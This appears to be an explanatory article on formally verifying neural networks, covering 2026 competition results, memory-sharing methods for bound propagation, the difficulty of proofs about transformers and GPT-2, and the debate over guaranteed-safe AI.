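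A model's structure can make an exact check over all inputs feasible. Simas examined a digit classifier that receives 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary to do so on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. The classifier is a decision tree, so the proof only had to compare its leaves. If the same values in the remaining blocks are compatible with two leaves that make different predictions, removing the other blocks changes at least one prediction.

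### What verifiers solved in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of them, vibecheck 92 per cent, and the third-placed program, PyRAT, 79 per cent.

This table shows results for the two leading programs:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved |
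|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% | 95% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 79% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

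The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out images that a basic bound could settle.

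Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and solved only 3 per cent of the problems in a benchmark of plain fully connected networks. The transformer benchmark also excludes images for which an attack had found a counterexample, so it may not expose false proofs, as Ladner and colleagues warn.

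SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, shows how much the search contributes. It runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

The competition report also describes a larger test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 images and timed out on 2,994, using about 35 days of computing time on them without reaching an answer. Widening one CIFAR-10 network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of timeouts from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent and lowered the share of images classified correctly with a proof of robustness from 66 to 60 per cent.

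On three traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 claims, but no program proved any of the other nine. These networks replace the ReLU with a function that jumps between −1 and 1.

### More memory, the same bounds

Bound propagation normally keeps a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two methods from the training of large models to spread this data over two GPUs.

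One method stores half of the weights on each GPU and reassembles them one layer at a time. It produces the same bounds as a single GPU. In runs without branch and bound, it reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on networks with very wide layers.

The other method also divides the calculation, which halved peak memory on a network with one wide layer. In deeper networks, it has to use interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. The bounds for a six-layer network were still valid but looser by up to 792.

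Neither method makes bounds tighter, and the memory saving disappears during branch and bound because the verifier has to store adjustable slopes for the neurons in every part of the search. For a digit classifier, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes between GPUs as a next step.

### Why language models are harder

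To compute an attention score, a transformer multiplies activations that can both vary over the region. As with other products, splitting reduces the error of the linear bounds but never removes it.

The scores then pass through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this total. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three positions, whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the second weight to equal the first. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first position always gets the most attention.

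Tracking relations between activations takes more computation. A zonotope describes a set of activations as a centre plus adjustable amounts of several fixed directions, so activations that share a direction vary together. Winninger, Urban and Wei explain in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (2025) that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. A more expressive version can, but existing programs need a MILP solver to compute bounds from it, which can take exponential time.

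The bounds get looser with depth. In GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the position that receives the most attention stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Using CROWN, they proved this for 43.5 per cent of cases in the first layer and 0.2 per cent in the second. Attacks found no counterexample in 73 per cent of cases in the first layer and 78 per cent in the second, so the claims didn't become less plausible. Errors compound in the same way in proofs that follow a mechanism through several layers.

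Long texts can also weaken the bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) describes an experiment with a small recurrent network that reads text one character at a time. Interval arithmetic couldn't certify any change, however small, to a character 128 or more positions back. Zonotopes certified small changes 1,024 positions back on the six samples tested, but took 135 seconds instead of 3.

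Text also has no natural small region to verify, because one word can't change slightly into another the way a pixel can become slightly brighter. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or word parts) allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of length 20, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore usually bound changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. According to Zhang and colleagues' calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the change needed to reach another token, so the only real text in such a region is the original.

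The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses larger regions. One task is to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each question, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, converted each variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. The leading verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 claims and refuting 662. The proofs cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produces the numbers. A new wording may also fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

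Many claims about language models are too imprecise to verify. Proving that a model never deceives its users would require an exact definition of which answers are deceptive in which conversations. A second model could label the answers, but the proof would then show only that the first model never gives an answer that the second would label deceptive.

In a few cases, a network can supply part of the definition. One competition benchmark uses an image generator to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier proves that a classifier recognises every version the generator can produce from a given region. Several programs solved all 72 of these problems, but the results apply to real handwriting only to the extent that the generator's images resemble it.

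### Proofs about GPT-2 and larger models

Proofs over a region of embeddings have covered first-layer attention in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues examined two attention heads that earlier researchers had described as finding repeated names. They used 60 sentences and allowed every number in the embeddings to change by up to 0.0005. They proved that the most attended position stays the same in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other. With an allowed change of 0.002, they could not prove it for either head.

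Somani's proofs cover a circuit in a rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 listed prompts. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen aim to bound larger models. Their results for later layers and for GPT-2's next-word predictions rely on an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not certificates in the sense used here. The same applies to their results for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), which took about 45 minutes per example.

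Proofs about a single prompt avoid much of this difficulty. *BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a language model's output meets a constraint. It searches a tree of possible outputs, much as CORELS searches prefixes of rule lists, and extends the most probable partial output first. If the outputs found so far include 60 per cent of the total probability that meets the constraint and 30 per cent that breaks it, the probability of meeting the constraint is between 60 and 70 per cent. BEAVER runs the model instead of bounding its layers, so attention and depth don't loosen the result. It can therefore work on models larger than GPT-2, but each result covers only one prompt.

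### The dispute over frontier systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for making powerful AI systems safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

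Such a proof could cover a small system that a frontier model designs, instead of the frontier model's own weights. For example, the model could design a small controller for a water treatment plant, and the verifier could prove that the controller keeps the chlorine level within safe limits. The computation required would then depend on the size of the controller and the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes how much formal verification can achieve. A proof is about a mathematical description, so its conclusion may be false of the physical world if the description is wrong. Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model and measure precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

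The GPT-2 results support the critics on proofs about frontier models themselves. They are less relevant to proofs about small systems that such models design, which are sometimes practical to verify. The main weakness of those proofs is the world model. For example, the ACAS Xu proofs guarantee the network's advice for given sensor readings, but not that the readings are correct or that the pilot's response will prevent a collision.

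Proving things only about the designed system leaves out much of what interpretability researchers want to know. A proof that the water controller is safe doesn't show how the model that designed it works or what else it might do.

### Finding a proof and running it

In 2026, AI-written proofs made verifying ordinary software far less work. Much of that work had been the time experts spent writing proofs in a form a computer could check. Short proofs often exist for ordinary software because programmers usually have reasons to expect their code to work, such as knowing that a counter never passes the end of a list, but a trained network doesn't come with such reasons.

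A better argument can sometimes remove most of the computation too. Suppose we want to prove that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only 20. A search that places one pigeon at a time could try all 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) ways to place the first 20, but counting the pigeons and holes proves it in one step. The cubic proof for the models that find the largest of four numbers also avoided most of the computation, but researchers first had to work out how the models used attention. If AI systems can find such explanations, they could reduce both the human work and the computation.

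Some true claims about ReLU networks, like some true claims of optimality, probably have only very long proofs.

AI can also reduce the work needed to build verifiers. Vibecheck, a verifier coded by AI, solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN in the main track. But it uses the same general approach of bounding and splitting, so its search can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

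AI systems could do more to reduce the computation by designing models that are easier to verify. Simas recommends preserving the structure that makes a claim checkable, because recovering that structure from a finished model can be as hard as solving the original problem.
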